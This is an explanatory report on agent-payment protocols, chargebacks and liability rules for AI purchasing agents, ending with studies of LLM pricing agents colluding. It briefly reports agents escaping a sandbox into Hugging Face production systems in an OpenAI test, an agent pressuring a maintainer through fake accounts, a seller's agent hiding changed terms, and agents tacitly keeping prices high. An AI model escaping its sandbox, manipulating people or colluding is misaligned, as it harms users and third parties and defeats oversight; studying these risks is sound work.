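A2A, the protocol the two agents use to exchange messages, has its own security provisions. It reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). AGNTCY makes identity software for agents, so it has an interest in pointing out what A2A lacks, but it quotes the specification at length.

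An agent's card can carry a digital signature, which lets the purchasing agent confirm that the card came from the web domain it claims. According to a guide hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation, two of A2A's software kits include code for signing and checking cards, although developers still have to connect it. A valid signature shows that a supplier controls its domain, but not that the supplier is honest.

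A2A also requires an agent to check a caller's permissions whenever the caller tries to view, cancel or otherwise act on a task. A competitor therefore should not be able to list the buyer's open negotiations, although each agent decides what its permissions mean.

Version 1.0 added a way for an agent to pause mid-task and ask for authorisation. If the agent is working for another agent, that one can pause too, and the request passes up the chain until it reaches a person. For example, if Y's agent needed permission to shut off a circuit in the data centre, it would pause, X's agent would pause too, and somebody at X could decide.

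AGNTCY points out that A2A deliberately does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. A2A messages also have no standard field naming the action an agent wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from ordinary text, and a fixed program has little to check. AGNTCY proposes a signed permission, which nobody issues yet. It would name the task, the allowed actions and a short lifetime, and would narrow each time one agent delegated to another.

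AGNTCY cites an OpenAI security test to show why these permissions matter. In the test, agents escaped from a sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. AGNTCY blames permissions tied to the agent rather than to the task. That argument is only partly convincing, because the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, and an agent that can exploit such flaws may also get around a narrow permission. The argument is stronger for ordinary mistakes, such as leaving an agent with last month's access to a supplier's systems.

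The pause would not have prevented the undersized circuit in the data-centre example, because every agent had the authority it needed and Y's agent had not detected that it had misread the power figure.

### How Visa's protocol identifies agents

AP2 tries to limit what an agent can do without deciding whether the agent is trustworthy. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals more directly with who the agent is. Visa and the internet company Cloudflare announced it in October 2025, according to Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*.

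An approved agent signs each request it sends to a merchant's website. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes checking this signature as the merchant's main task. The merchant's software rebuilds the signed text from the request and uses the agent's public key to confirm that nobody has altered the request. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that the merchant, or a company that runs its web infrastructure, compares the signature with Visa's registry of approved agents. Other signatures in the protocol help the merchant recognise the customer and take payment.

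The supplier could use this protocol to tell a genuine purchasing agent from a malicious bot, but it would still need something like a mandate to learn whether the manager had authorised spending $18,500 on four servers.

| Protocol | Identity | Authority | When a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Ties an open mandate to one agent's key, but leaves it to other protocols to decide which agents to trust | Signed limits on items, sellers, amounts and dates | The company that checks must reject the mandate and send the agent a signed error |
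| A2A, as AGNTCY describes it | An agent's card can carry a signature tied to its web domain | Each agent sets its own rules and can pause to ask for permission | The task can wait until someone grants permission |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | A signature identifies an agent that Visa has approved | Extra signatures support customer recognition and payment | The merchant can turn the agent away |

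AP2 imposes the clearest duty to stop. It does less to make companies report problems, because the signed error goes back to the agent, which may have caused the problem. AP2 does not require the supplier to tell the manager or warn other sellers. In A2A, a pause is used to request permission rather than to report the other side's behaviour, and a failed signature under Visa's protocol alerts only the company that checked it. An agent that one supplier rejects can therefore try the next.

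### Know-your-agent schemes and NIST's work

Payment companies hope to close part of this gap with "know-your-agent" schemes, named after the checks that banks make on new customers. On 10 September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa (2026) announced that they had begun working on a framework for recognising one another's trusted agents.

Visa, Mastercard and Ant International want to link every agent to a verified person or business, test agents against shared security and behavioural requirements, and monitor their transactions continuously. If this works, a supplier could find out which company is behind an unfamiliar agent, and an agent that misbehaved could lose its certification across several networks. But so far the companies have only committed to exploring common principles. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework*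 (2026) reports that each network will also keep its own approval and risk processes, so one network might recognise an agent but decline a payment that another would accept.

The companies are working through BuildFin.ai, a group convened by Singapore's central bank, and drawing on SAFR, a framework the bank published in July. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that SAFR covers what an agent may do, how to assess an action before it takes effect and which records to keep. SAFR is a proposal rather than regulatory guidance, so banks do not have to follow it.

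The US standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Its cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on a possible project about identifying agents and authorising their actions. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, so they would affect the server purchase only if the companies or their software suppliers adopted them.

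Two recent trials are closer to working practice. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes a live pilot in which an agent pays invoices that a buyer has already approved. Billtrust, which serves suppliers, uses Visa's protocol to authenticate the agent, and BILL, which serves buyers, then completes the payment.

In the other trial, an agent run by the South Korean card company Hyundai Card managed a euro account at Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. When the agent requested a currency exchange, Kinexys first had to verify its identity and compare the request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. An agent run by Kinexys could then carry out the trade, refer it to a person or refuse. Two companies' agents did deal with each other under fixed checks in this trial, but the companies already had a banking relationship and each used only one agent.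 Daly considers both trials far from agents choosing suppliers and negotiating terms on their own.

### A valid signature on a bad deal

Even if every check works, a signature shows only that the manager approved certain limits, not that the manager wanted this deal. Suppose one approved supplier sells the four servers for $14,000, but another supplier's agent persuades the purchasing agent to pay $19,900. The seller is on the list, the items are right and the price is below the maximum, so everyone accepts the order.

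According to AP2's documentation, the mandate still limits the damage if the agent chooses badly. In this example the firm overpays by $5,900, but it can't lose more than $20,000 on the purchase. AP2 sets similar limits on repeated purchases. If the agent may make up to *n* payments of at most *M* each, with a total budget of *B*, the firm can spend no more than the smaller of *nM* and *B*. Twelve payments of up to $1,000 with a budget of $6,000 therefore put $6,000 at risk. This works only if the companies that check the mandates keep track of earlier payments.

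This is better than giving an agent an unrestricted company card. But it limits only what the firm spends, and the firm can lose more than that on a bad purchase. If the servers arrive three weeks late, it might lose an important customer.

The manager could get more protection from a narrower mandate that names one supplier, one model and a maximum price of $14,500. But then the manager has done most of the shopping, and the agent has little left to negotiate. The agent is useful partly because it is free to make choices, and that freedom also makes a bad deal possible.

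Software also has to be able to check the limits. Version 0.2 defines limits on items and sellers for the checkout mandate, but none on warranties or delivery dates. Developers can add new kinds of limit by specifying how to test them. If a supplier's software does not recognise a new limit, the supplier has to treat the check as failed, which is safe but may mean the manager has to come back to approve the order. A signature also cannot prevent the manager from misreading the limits or approving them without much thought.

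The checks also don't help when each purchase is acceptable but thousands of them together cause harm. If consumers' agents all switch energy retailer on the same day, each agent could hold a valid mandate.

### Whether rival standards can work together

A supplier can only check a mandate that its software can read. Google, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International have each introduced a protocol for agent payments, and VentureBeat also counts OpenAI and Stripe among Visa's competitors. Visa's first specifications apply only to its own network, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. Ant's protocol rates how far to trust an agent, using a scheme that FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol* describes as proprietary. A small supplier might have to support several protocols or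 turn away some buyers' agents.

Defenders can answer that many of the protocols do different jobs. The purchasing agent could identify itself through Visa's protocol, negotiate through A2A and prove it is authorized to spend through AP2. Some protocols also share technical parts. Mastercard tells merchants in its guide to verify signatures in a format called Web Bot Auth, which Visa's protocol also uses.

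The companies are also moving some of the work to the FIDO Alliance, a neutral industry association that develops standards for secure logins. Google has donated AP2 to the alliance, and its *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents the transfer as a way to keep AP2 independent of any one platform. Members from Mastercard and Visa lead the alliance's payments group, which is starting from contributions by Google and Mastercard. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a second group on how users delegate actions to agents.

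Competitors are writing these specifications together, which helps because a standard that Visa and Mastercard both support would reach most merchants that take cards. But the competitors still have to agree on the details, and merchants have to install the result. AP2's mandates carry a version number that must match exactly, so a supplier's old software would reject a mandate written for a new, incompatible version.

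Until most suppliers have upgraded, many agents will meet sellers that cannot check a mandate. AP2 has an error message for this, and an agent that receives it can switch to an ordinary checkout. The firm loses the protocol's protection if the agent does this, but it can tell the agent to stop and wait for the manager instead. A dishonest seller could send the same message to avoid the checks, so a cautious firm would probably give its agent that instruction from the start.

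## The case for payment-network rules that say who bears the loss

A supplier has little reason to pay for software that checks mandates if the buyer bears the loss from a bad order. A payment network could change this by requiring suppliers to refund any order that broke the buyer's limits if they accepted it without checking. Suppliers would then compare the cost of the software with the cost of refunds, and many would probably install the software.

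Supporters of this approach want networks to decide in advance who pays when an agent's purchase goes wrong, and to leave the safeguards to that party. If the network puts the loss on a company that can do something about the problem, that company has a reason to find the cheapest fix that works. The network itself does not need to know how to make a purchasing agent reliable. Deciding in advance also spares the buyer from suing a developer or a foreign supplier over a few hundred dollars.

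Card networks can enforce such a rule more easily than most organisations because every bank that issues their cards or handles merchants' card payments has agreed to their rules. The money passes through those banks, so they can take a payment back from a merchant without a court order.

### How a chargeback works

A card payment usually involves a cardholder, the bank that issued the card, a merchant, the merchant's bank, and a network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network connects the two banks and writes the rules for both. Suppose the firm that bought the servers disputes the payment.

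1. The firm tells its issuing bank what went wrong. For many kinds of complaint it has about four months to do so.
2. The bank checks whether the complaint matches one of the reasons that the network's rules allow. It may credit the firm's account while it investigates.
3. The bank files the dispute through the network, which takes the money from the supplier's bank and returns it to the issuing bank.
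4. The supplier's bank takes the money from the supplier, usually with a fee on top.
5. The supplier accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as the order and proof of delivery.
6. The issuing bank reviews the evidence and decides whether to drop the dispute. If the two banks still disagree, the network can make a final ruling.

The details vary between networks, but the customer's bank, which issued the card, always has a lot of influence. According to Stanford University's guidance on card payments, the payment company Stripe passes on a merchant's evidence, but the customer's bank decides the outcome.

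A chargeback can therefore undo part of a deal without the supplier's consent, but it returns only the money. If the supplier has already shipped the servers, it has to get them back itself.

### Authorised, delivered and still wrong

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of the company Integria AI, gives an example of a purchase that this process handles badly. A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags.

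The user gave the agent permission to spend the money, and each merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Visa's rules sort disputes into four groups, and a dispute over the holiday doesn't fit easily into any of them.

| Group of disputes | Typical complaint | Why the holiday does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A thief used the card | The user let the agent pay |
| Authorisation | The merchant took payment without the bank's approval | The bank approved each payment |
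| Processing errors | The merchant charged twice or charged the wrong amount | The charges match the bookings |
| Consumer disputes | The goods never arrived, were defective or did not match their description | The flights and hotel match their descriptions |

Some mistakes by agents do give grounds for a dispute. If the hotel had advertised itself as beachfront, the family could complain about the description. Other mistakes are easy to fix without a dispute. The Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* lists buying the wrong item, choosing the wrong size or colour, and buying from the wrong merchant. A shop will often take back a shirt in the wrong size, but the airline has already said it won't refund the flights.

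Reshmi Suresh, who leads work on purchases by agents at the payment processor Worldpay, finds the same gap in the networks' new programmes for agents. Suresh writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the rules for fraud are fairly clear. If an agent proves its identity and pays with a properly issued token, the issuing bank generally carries the fraud risk. But the programmes don't clearly determine who absorbs the loss when a shopper complains that the agent misunderstood an instruction, which isn't fraud. US law on electronic transfers doesn't help much either, because it treats a payment as either authorised or not.

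PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. In the US, a credit card holder can dispute a charge for goods that the merchant did not deliver as agreed, while the federal rules for debit cards mainly cover unauthorised or incorrect transfers.

The buying firm in the server purchase has a slightly better argument than the family. It had lowered its spending limit before the deal closed, so it could tell its bank that the agent no longer had authority for that price. But the firm would probably lose the dispute, because the card was valid, the supplier had no notice of the new limit, and the servers arrived as described. Many of the legal protections for cardholders also wouldn't apply, because they cover consumers rather than companies.

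Refunding everyone who blames an agent would be unfair to merchants. A shopper who regrets buying a jacket could claim that the agent misunderstood, and the bank may see how much the agent spent but not what the shopper told it to do. Suresh says issuing banks tend to side with the cardholder if the merchant has no signed record of the instructions. Worldpay earns its money from merchants, so Suresh has an interest in emphasising their side, but the problem seems real.

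### How a liability rule spread chip cards

The best-known precedent comes from EMV, the card industry's technical standard for chip cards, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. A magnetic stripe holds fixed data that a criminal can copy onto a counterfeit card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a copy is useless at a chip terminal.

Until 1 October 2015, the issuing bank in the US generally paid when a criminal used a counterfeit card in a shop. The shop had little reason to buy a chip terminal because it would pay for the terminal and the bank would get most of the benefit. On that date, the main card networks changed who bore the loss. If a criminal copied a chip card and used the copy in a shop that could read only magnetic stripes, the shop's bank had to pay and could charge the shop. If the shop had a chip terminal but the issuing bank had not given its customer a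 chip card, the issuing bank still paid.

Shops responded gradually. Visa counted about 400,000 US merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million by June 2019. It also reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Petrol stations took much longer because replacing the card readers in pumps was expensive, and the networks postponed their deadline from 2017 to April 2021.

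The 87% figure slightly overstates the rule's effect because it leaves out merchants that had not upgraded. Criminals also moved online, where a chip terminal does not help. The Federal Reserve found that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the liability shift did not cause the whole increase. The networks clearly got merchants to install the safeguard, but they did less to reduce fraud overall.

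It also helped that the networks could apply the rule without judging anyone's behaviour, because it depended on whether the terminal could read a chip. A similar rule for agents could depend on whether the developer sent a signed mandate and whether the merchant checked it. This would work for an order above the signed limit but not for the family's holiday, because both companies could have followed the procedure and the agent could still have picked the wrong weekend.

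### How the UK splits the cost of payment scams

A British rule covers a case closer to the wrong purchase, because the customer approved the payment. In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer, for example by posing as a builder whose invoice is due. The customer authorised the transfer, so the older rules on unauthorised payments do not require a refund.

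Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required a fraud victim's bank or payment company to refund the money, normally within five business days. The company that received the transfer must then repay half of the refund. The rule covers individuals, small charities and very small businesses, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending company can deduct up to £100. A company can refuse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, but it can't refuse a vulnerable customer for negligence.

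The regulator split the cost because each company can help prevent scams in different ways. The sending company can warn the customer or hold an unusual payment. The receiving company can check who is opening an account and freeze it when money arrives from several strangers. Under an earlier voluntary code, the sending bank usually bore most of the cost, so the receiving company had much less reason to look for scammers.

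The rule has helped victims, who got back 86% of the money lost in covered scams during its first three months, according to the regulator. The evidence on prevention is weaker. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted 20% fewer cases of this fraud in 2024 than in 2023, but the rule applied for only the last 12 weeks of 2024. In the first half of 2025, cases fell 8% from a year earlier, while losses rose 12% to about £258 million. Perhaps the companies stopped many small scams and missed some large ones. Criminals also change their methods, so comparing years cannot isolate the rule's effect.

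The rule would not refund the family's holiday, because it covers scams and excludes disputes with a genuine seller over what the customer bought. But it shows that a regulator can make companies share a loss even if the customer approved the payment.

### What the card networks offer so far

In April 2026, American Express announced the clearest promise to cover agents' mistakes. Its Amex Agent Purchase Protection will "in the future" protect eligible customers from charges related to an agent's error, according to PYMNTS's *American Express to Back Purchases Made by Customers’ AI Agents*. According to CardRates's description of the company's press release, the agent must be registered, the customer must have authorized it to complete the purchase, and the agent must send American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent, a verified record of what the customer wanted.

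This promise could cover a booking for the wrong weekend if the record included the dates. It would be less useful for a request like "a hotel near the beach" because somebody would have to decide whether 40 minutes away counts as near. Suresh adds that the promise covers the cardholder but does not settle how much of the loss the merchant must bear.

In October, Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) reported that American Express was also developing a system to check a customer's intent before an agent completes a payment. Each transaction has to match the preferences and stay within the limits the customer has set. Supporters of liability rules would expect this, since a company that has promised to pay for errors has a reason to prevent them. But American Express might have developed the system without that promise, to attract customers.

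In September 2026, Mastercard began letting people give an AI agent a virtual card. The cardholder can cap the spending, limit the agent to certain retailers or require approval before checkout. Mastercard has also developed Verifiable Intent, a record of who authorised the agent and what it could buy. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Mastercard promised these purchases the same protections as any other card purchase. When *Fortune* asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, Mastercard referred to this record and did not name a party.

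Visa was still rolling out its main programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, at that time. Suresh describes one part of it, which launched in April as a pilot with a handful of partners. The pilot gives companies that offer agents a single connection for verifying agents and issuing payment tokens. Merchants can then accept the payments through their existing arrangements with Visa.

EMVCo, the body that maintains the chip-card standard, has set up a task force on payments by agents. Suresh expects its work to help with new liability rules eventually, but writes that "no liability shift exists yet". The networks have so far put more work into recording what a customer authorised than into deciding who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

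| Network | What it offers | Who pays if an authorised agent buys the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| American Express | Planned protection for eligible customers who use registered agents | American Express protects the customer; the merchant's share is unclear |
| Mastercard | Virtual cards for agents, spending controls and a record of the instructions | Existing card protections apply, but Mastercard has not named who pays |
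| Visa | Verification of agents and payment tokens | No new rule for an agent's misjudgement |

American Express can make its promise more easily than Visa and Mastercard can, because it issues many of its own cards. They would have to impose the cost on other companies, such as the thousands of banks that issue cards on their networks.

### What happens when ChatGPT buys something

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says the company built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet works with "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents, which have their own cloud computers and browsers.

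After a dot fills a basket on a merchant's website, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own expiry date and security code. The dot pays with the token and never sees the real card details (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*).

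PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean software forum, describes how ChatGPT Wallet's terms divide responsibility. An approval covers only the merchant, items, amount, card and delivery details shown on the screen, and the agent must ask again if something important changes before payment. The merchant handles cancellations and refunds, and the issuing bank handles disputes. The wallet accepts credit cards but not debit cards.

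OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on the day of the launch, make users responsible for transactions that agents carry out for them. Users must give suitable guidance on purchases, monitor their accounts, and promptly raise any error with their bank or payment provider. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the wallet keeps a card's existing protection for eligible disputes, such as a defective item. But none of these terms requires OpenAI to refund a purchase made because its model misread an instruction.

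This is fairly reasonable while the user has to approve everything. If the dot puts the wrong flight in the basket, the user has a chance to notice the date. Some users will miss the mistake, especially if it involves a condition several screens away on the airline's site, but they at least saw what they were buying.

The arrangement becomes harder to defend if users stop approving each purchase, because a user would then be responsible for a flight they had never seen. OpenAI expects that people will eventually set limits on spending, categories or time periods and leave the rest to the agent. Wagman thinks this change is inevitable and desirable, because an agent that needs approval every time is little more than a quicker checkout.

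Few shoppers seem ready to let AI agents buy unsupervised. In a survey for the payments company ACI Worldwide, which Sataua cites, 7% of US and UK fashion shoppers said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. So the networks don't yet have much experience of how often unsupervised agents make mistakes.

Banks can limit their own risk by choosing how agents may pay. JPMorgan Chase is blocking agents from shopping with card details that customers give them, as PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported on the day ChatGPT Wallet launched. Customers can still add Chase credit cards to the wallet after approving the connection in the bank's app. Later that month, American Express told customers that agents signing in with their credentials might no longer be able to connect, according to Slashdot's *Will AI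 Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). These restrictions push agents towards routes that the banks can control, which reduces the risk of stolen card numbers and passwords. They don't reduce the risk that an agent makes a mistake, such as booking the wrong weekend.

### Charging the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply

Wagman wants companies to settle in advance who pays for such mistakes, and suggests asking which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The idea has a long history in law. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should try to reduce the combined cost of accidents and accident prevention.

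The answer is not obvious for agents. Wagman lists several candidates:

- a user whose request was unclear;
- the developer of a model that misunderstood the request;
- a merchant, if its agent talked the user's agent into a worse deal;
- the platform, for the order in which it listed the choices;
- the company that processed the payment.

An invented example shows how a network might choose between two of them. Suppose one developer's agents make 100,000 purchases of $200 each, and 1% are wrong. If a wrong purchase is worth nothing to the user, the 1,000 mistakes cost $200,000.

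The developer could have a second model compare every order with the user's instructions. This costs $0.50 per purchase and prevents 70% of the loss. The merchants could instead have their software ask the agent to confirm important details, such as the date and the refund terms. That costs $0.30 per purchase and prevents 30% of the loss.

The developer's check costs $50,000 and prevents $140,000 of losses, for a net saving of $90,000. The merchants' check costs $30,000 and prevents $60,000, for a net saving of $30,000. The developer is therefore the better party to bear the loss, even though its check costs more.

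Now suppose the merchants' agents cause most of the mistakes, as when the airline's agent removed the checked bags. The developer's check prevents only 20% of the loss because the order appears to match the instructions. The merchants' check prevents 60% because they can stop their agents from changing the terms without saying so. The costs of the checks stay the same.

| Who runs a check | Cost of the check | Total cost if the developer prevents 70% and merchants 30% | Total cost if the developer prevents 20% and merchants 60% |
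|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| The developer | $50,000 | $110,000 | $210,000 |
| The merchants | $30,000 | $170,000 | $110,000 |

The totals include the cost of the check and the losses it fails to prevent. With the new figures, the developer's check costs $10,000 more than it saves, so the merchants are the better party to charge.

Charging the wrong party can mean that nobody installs a check. If the network charged the developer in the second case, checking would cost the developer more than it saved, so the developer would pay the $200,000 instead. The merchants could have prevented most of the loss for $30,000, but they would have no reason to spend it. The developer could offer to pay them to check, but it would need agreements with thousands of merchants.

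If a network does not know which case it faces, it could borrow the UK's equal split. With the first set of figures, the developer's half of the prevented loss is $70,000, so it would still pay $50,000 for its check. With the second, the merchants' half is $60,000, so they would still pay $30,000 for theirs. The split leads to the better check in both cases, but it also halves each party's incentive. If the developer's check cost $0.80 per purchase instead of $0.50, it would cost $80,000 and prevent $140,000 in losses in the first case. The developer would save only $70,000 of that, so it would probably not pay for the check.

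The calculation also depends on how often agents make mistakes. Let *p* be the share of purchases that are wrong, *L* the average loss from each, *r* the share of the loss that a check prevents and *c* the cost of the check per purchase. The check is worth its cost if:

*r* × *p* × *L* > *c*

In the first case, the developer's check prevents 0.7 × 0.01 × $200 = $1.40 of loss per purchase, which is more than the $0.50 it costs. If better models reduced the error rate to 0.3%, the same check would prevent only $0.42 of loss per purchase, and it would be cheaper to skip the check and refund the mistakes. The same could be true if users can return most wrong purchases, because the average loss is then much less than $200. A network would need to revisit its rule as models and return policies change.

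Checks can also block correct orders. Suppose the developer's check wrongly blocks 1% of the 99,000 correct orders, and a merchant loses $20 of profit on each. Merchants lose $19,800, and the developer pays none of it. A developer that is liable for every mistaken purchase may make its check too strict. OpenAI warns that merchants' own fraud systems may similarly reject legitimate purchases by agents.

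Actual disputes would probably mix both cases, so a network might need different rules for different complaints. It could charge the developer when an agent books the wrong date and the merchant when its agent hides a change in the terms. If the user asked only for "a nice weekend away", the user should perhaps bear some of the loss. Banks already sort chargebacks in a similar way, but they would need a reliable record of the instructions and the negotiation to choose the right category.

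Full refunds could also make users careless. The UK rule guards against this with its £100 deduction and its exception for gross negligence. A card network could similarly refuse a refund if the user ignored a clear question from the agent, such as whether a nonrefundable ticket was acceptable. Wagman wants mandates to require agents to ask before accepting certain trade-offs.

### Whether the rule-writers will accept the cost

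Wagman doubts that companies will settle liability fairly by themselves. They can agree on common message formats because everyone benefits when systems work together, but with liability "every party at the table would prefer the loss to land somewhere else".

Their behaviour so far supports this. OpenAI's terms make users responsible for an agent's transactions and refer them to their banks for any errors. Worldpay is lobbying on behalf of merchants for rules that don't unduly burden any single party. AP2 leaves the payment networks to decide who bears the loss. The most direct proposal to make developers pay came from a New York enforcement attorney, who argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS.

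The networks also want to write the rules for commercial reasons. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes Visa and Mastercard as competing to control how companies give AI permission to pay, not just to process more payments. A network may hesitate to send large bills to developers it depends on for new business, or to charge banks it depends on.

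The chip-card shift suggests that self-interest does not always stop payment networks from imposing a strict rule. Counterfeit fraud was expensive for banks and bad for confidence in cards, so the networks imposed costs on merchants even though many complained. But the networks already had contracts with banks, which had contracts with merchants, and most AI developers have never been part of that chain. A network could bring them in by requiring any developer that registers an agent to accept liability for certain errors. Some developers might then leave their agents unregistered and have them pay like ordinary shoppers, unless banks and merchants turned those agents away.

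A developer would also need a way to fund the refunds. With the first set of figures in the example, it would have to cover $1.10 per purchase: $0.50 for the check and $0.60 for the mistakes that remain. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases through its wallet for now, so it would have to recover this from subscriptions. A 1% commission on a $200 purchase would bring in $2, which is more than enough. But Wagman warns that an agent whose provider earns money from merchants has a conflict of interest that the user cannot see, and might favour the merchant that pays the most commission. Wagman therefore wants agents to have an enforceable duty of loyalty to their users, and wants rules on disclosing paid influence.

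Insurance could spread the cost without a commission. Once a rule says who is liable, an insurer can estimate the risk and charge for it, and could charge less to a developer with a good check. But insurers would first need data on how often agents make mistakes, and, like the banks, they would struggle to tell a real mistake from a shopper's change of mind.

### Payments that a network cannot reverse

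Companies often pay large bills by bank transfer, not by card. If the buying firm had sent the supplier a transfer, it would have had no chargeback process to use. Suresh explicitly leaves open how liability should work for payments outside the card networks. A cryptocurrency payment is harder still to recover, because once the transfer is final, only the recipient can send the money back.

The UK rule partly avoids this problem. The two payment companies refund the victim with their own money, so the victim's bank does not have to recover the transfer from the scammer first. A regulator could in principle require the same for certain mistakes by agents. But it would need authority over both companies, which is why the UK rule does not cover transfers abroad. If two agents pay each other directly from cryptocurrency wallets that their owners control, there may be no payment company to charge.

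Refunds for mistakes could also be much more expensive than refunds for scams. Every dissatisfied customer of a genuine supplier might have a claim, and the payment companies would have to investigate whether the servers, the price or the delivery date matched what the firm wanted. They might respond by charging more for transfers or refusing payment orders from agents.

### Harm without a disputed payment

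Even an excellent refund rule covers only the amount paid. If a firm buys servers that never arrive, a chargeback could return the purchase price, but it would not compensate the firm for customers it lost in the meantime.

People outside the deal have even less recourse. In the data-centre example, the tenant with the damaged equipment had not paid any of the three companies whose agents planned the circuit, so it had no transaction to dispute. Neither does a company whose confidential data an agent leaks during a negotiation, nor did the software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 pressured through fake accounts.

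A chargeback system also depends on somebody noticing a bad payment and complaining. If sellers' agents slowly raise prices together, a buyer who pays 5% too much still receives what they ordered at the price they accepted. And when consumers' agents all switch energy retailer on the same day, no single payment is wrong.

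## The case for an outside authority when no single agent is at fault

When sellers' agents slowly raise prices together, the companies running them could stop it, but they earn more if they don't. Supporters of an outside authority argue that someone with no stake in the deals has to step in, and that this authority needs legal power over companies that share no marketplace or payment network.

Reid and colleagues provide a starting point for this view, although they make no policy recommendations. They conclude that any one company's controls cannot prevent some failures between agents, and that some risks are no existing actor's responsibility. Among the harms that can arise without anyone being at fault, researchers have studied price collusion and the depletion of shared resources in some detail. They know much less about whether agents that behave alike could destabilise a market.

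### How agents can keep prices high without an agreement

Suppose two suppliers sell the same server, and each uses an agent to set its price every week. At the competitive price, each supplier earns $10,000 a week. If both charge more, each earns $15,000. If one agent then undercuts the other, its supplier earns $25,000 for one week, but the other agent cuts its price too, and both suppliers go back to earning $10,000.

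Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the agent values future profit. Let *δ* be the value today of a dollar earned next week. In thousands of dollars, keeping the price high is at least as profitable as undercutting if:

15 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 25 + 10*δ* / (1 − *δ*)

This simplifies to *δ* ≥ 2/3. An agent instructed to maximise long-run profit has a *δ* close to 1, so it has good reason to leave the price high. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it doesn't require either agent to send the other a message.

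Agents could also collude openly. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that agrees with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. The company using the agent could face an antitrust investigation and a dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the agreement. In such a case, investigators would at least have an agreement to look for.

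Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs could collude tacitly in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and learned by trial and error. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This response is evidence of collusion, whereas high prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete.

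Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer then tested language models as pricing agents. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they asked whether the agents would price above the competitive level, whether they would do so without instructions to collude, and what would cause it. In their main experiment, two agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the earlier prices and its own sales and could leave notes for its next turn, but it could not contact its rival.

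Prices settled above the competitive level. They were lower, but still above it, when the instructions reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The agents' notes often mentioned the risk of starting a price war. A company could therefore raise prices across its market without intending to, through the wording of a prompt.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer experiments have produced similar results. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers and found at least one that kept prices above the competitive level in both kinds of market. Agents can also avoid competing by specialising. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes simulations in which firms run by language models, with a memory of earlier rounds, divided the products between them without communicating.

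Collusion may be harder to sustain in real markets. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that real companies use different models, prompts and data, and they find that differences in patience undermine collusion. If one supplier's agent in the server example had a *δ* of 0.6, it would gain by undercutting, and the high price would not last.

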